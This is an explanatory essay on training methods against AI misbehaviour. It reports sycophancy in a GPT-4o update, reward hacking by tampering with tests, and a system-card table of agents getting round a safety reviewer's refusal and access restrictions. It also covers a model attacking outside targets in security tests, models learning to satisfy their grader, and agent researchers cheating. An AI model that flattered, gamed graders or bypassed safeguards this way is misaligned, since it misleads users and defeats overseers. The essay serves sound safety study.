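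OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies. Giving that feedback more weight can change which reply is rewarded most. Suppose, with made-up scores, that an honest reply gets 7 from the main signal and 5 from a model of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering reply gets 6 and 9. If the ratings model makes up 10% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 6.8 to 6.3. At 30%, the flattering reply scores higher, 6.9 to 6.4, although neither signal has changed. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the real effect came from the ratings, and the update also changed several other things.

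A thumbs-down shows that one user disliked one reply. OpenAI says it usually means something went wrong, but it doesn't show what. The user may have clicked because the reply was false or too long, because the model refused a request, or because the reply was right about something the user didn't want to hear. Users also have a personal stake that paid labellers lack. If the model praises a user's bad business idea, that user is the only person in a position to flag the reply, and may not do so because they like it.

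Users also tend to rate a reply before they have had time to act on its advice. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. When each reply gets a single reward, nothing that happens later in the user's life affects that reward, as if the discount factor were zero.

User flags are more useful when they come with a reason. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a newer model, describes a test built from conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. OpenAI checked whether the new model made the same error. A developer can look up whether a particular claim is false, which isn't possible with a bare thumbs-down.

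OpenAI also had better flags before it released the GPT-4o update. Some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because its other tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the model. It later called this the wrong decision. Flags are meant for situations like this, where the testers had recognised a fault that they couldn't measure.

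### Penalising cheating

Developers often reward a coding model for passing automated tests, which it can do by tampering with the tests or hard-coding the expected answers. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the research institute MIRI, says that AI agents often cheat like this, sometimes after being told not to.

A flat penalty for detected cheating can help. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), raising the penalty cut a small model's cheating from 38% to 15% on one set of programming problems and from 14% to 3% on another, neither of which was used in training. The penalty used information about whether the model had really cheated, so the flags were close to perfect. Removing every cheating example from the data before reinforcement learning worked even better during training, keeping cheating near zero. If developers have reliable flags, they should probably use them to clean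 the data first.

Less reliable flags may be less effective at reducing undesirable behaviour. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) used a language model as the judge, and the penalised model still cheated on 31.6% of test problems when it could alter the evaluator.

False alarms are a problem here too. *hacktrace* (2026) tested penalized rewards of the form $R - \lambda\psi$, where $R$ is the original reward, $\psi$ is a detector's score for cheating between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ is 10. One detector gave honest, correct solutions from training runs an average score of 0.34, which would reduce their reward by an average of 3.4 points. It scored 17% of them above 0.5, compared with 7% of honest solutions in its test data. One remedy is to ignore scores below 0.5 and subtract only $\lambda\max(0, \psi - 0.5)$. For a penalty based on self-reports, this raised the share of honest passes from 6.2%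 to 17.1%, but more cheating got through late in training.

Bad habits can also change form. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) adds new penalties as training goes on. For a model learning to act as a counsellor, the paper added a penalty at step 30 for restating the client's words at length before asking a question, one at step 47 for filler before the question, and one at step 87 for hedged disclaimers before an observation. All three look like the same habit of padding before the point.

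Laboratories now use such penalties in their largest models. OpenAI says that it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions wherever they came up in GPT-6 Astra's training. The card compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a planted shortcut during very hard security tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Trying to get round a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
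| Working around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work at OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI didn't build training tasks to match the shortcut test, so the zero is some evidence that the lesson carried over. But the two models differ in many ways, including pre-training data, so the table can't show how much the penalties contributed. The improvement is also much smaller in the broadest test, simulated coding work, where serious misbehaviour fell by about half. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who investigated an earlier break-in by OpenAI's agents, told readers not to take much comfort from the zeros. The news outlet Transformer quotes Greenblatt as saying it isn't encouraging when specific misbehaviours drop from a high rate to almost nothing.

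Another test in the same card supports some caution. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra simulated security challenges that it had already failed. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so it could behave differently in a real one.

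Penalising what a monitor detects can also make misbehaviour harder to see. OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor and is still investigating why, which is a reason to trust the low counts somewhat less.

### Learning what the grader wants

The cleaning robot could learn to hide dirt in an unflagged way even if it had no concept of the classifier. A language model can also act on its beliefs about what graders and training reward, because it has been trained on text about them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to measure because a model trying to satisfy its grader behaves identically to one trying to do what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

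They got round this by changing what the model believed. They took an early and a late version of o3, an OpenAI model, from a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and made two copies of each. One copy trained on thousands of invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents had the preferences the other way round. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

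| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more sensitive to the grader than the early one, not simply less honest, since it was the more honest of the two when it believed that the grader wanted honesty. The same trend appeared on average across 14 tests of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use, though more strongly in some than in others. Results changed comparatively little when the documents set users against leadership and involved no grader. In a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

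A falling count of flags can therefore mean either that the model has acquired the right aim or that it has learned to predict its grader. If developers penalise broken promises, the late version would probably keep its promises wherever it predicts a check. Højmark and colleagues point out that training can't penalise the motive, because a model that correctly predicts its grader gets as much reward as one with the right aim. The difference would show up only where the model predicts no grader, or one that is easy to fool.

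The released o3 may behave differently, because this run left out safety training. The experiment also depends on invented documents, which may have influenced the models in other ways. Both sets of documents made the early version more honest, probably because they repeatedly mentioned honesty.

### Faults with a measure and faults without one

AI agents can now do much of the work of removing a fault when a test for it exists. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, try to reduce ten faults in small language models. The faults included sycophancy, deception and cheating. For up to 48 hours, the agents repeatedly proposed a training method, trained with it for about 30 minutes and checked the score.

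Each fault had three to five tests. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}.$$

Going from 0.6 to 0.8 gives a share of 0.5. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the shares, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. For example, shares of 0.5 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.25 but a geometric mean of 0, so a method that fixed only one version of the fault scored zero.

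The leading methods also improved scores for all ten faults on a test the agents never saw. They beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults those researchers worked on. The agents had an advantage, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' leading method was the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In most of the 39, the agents re-ran an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score by chance.

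All of this depends on the agents having a score to improve, and Chen and colleagues say they would have none for a new or rare fault. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research that is hard to check may look convincing and still contain errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a fix that hadn't worked, which could be worse than making no progress.

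Flags could help turn the second kind of problem into the first. Chen and colleagues suggest a tool that takes a few examples of a newly discovered fault and builds a realistic test from them. With such a tool, OpenAI might have used its testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update to build a sycophancy test before the release.

But a test can miss some of the behaviour people objected to. In Chen and colleagues' study, sycophancy means giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. The GPT-4o update also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which a model can do even when the user has stated no false belief. A model could get a perfect score on a test of giving in to false beliefs and still encourage a user who is furious with a colleague to send an angry email.
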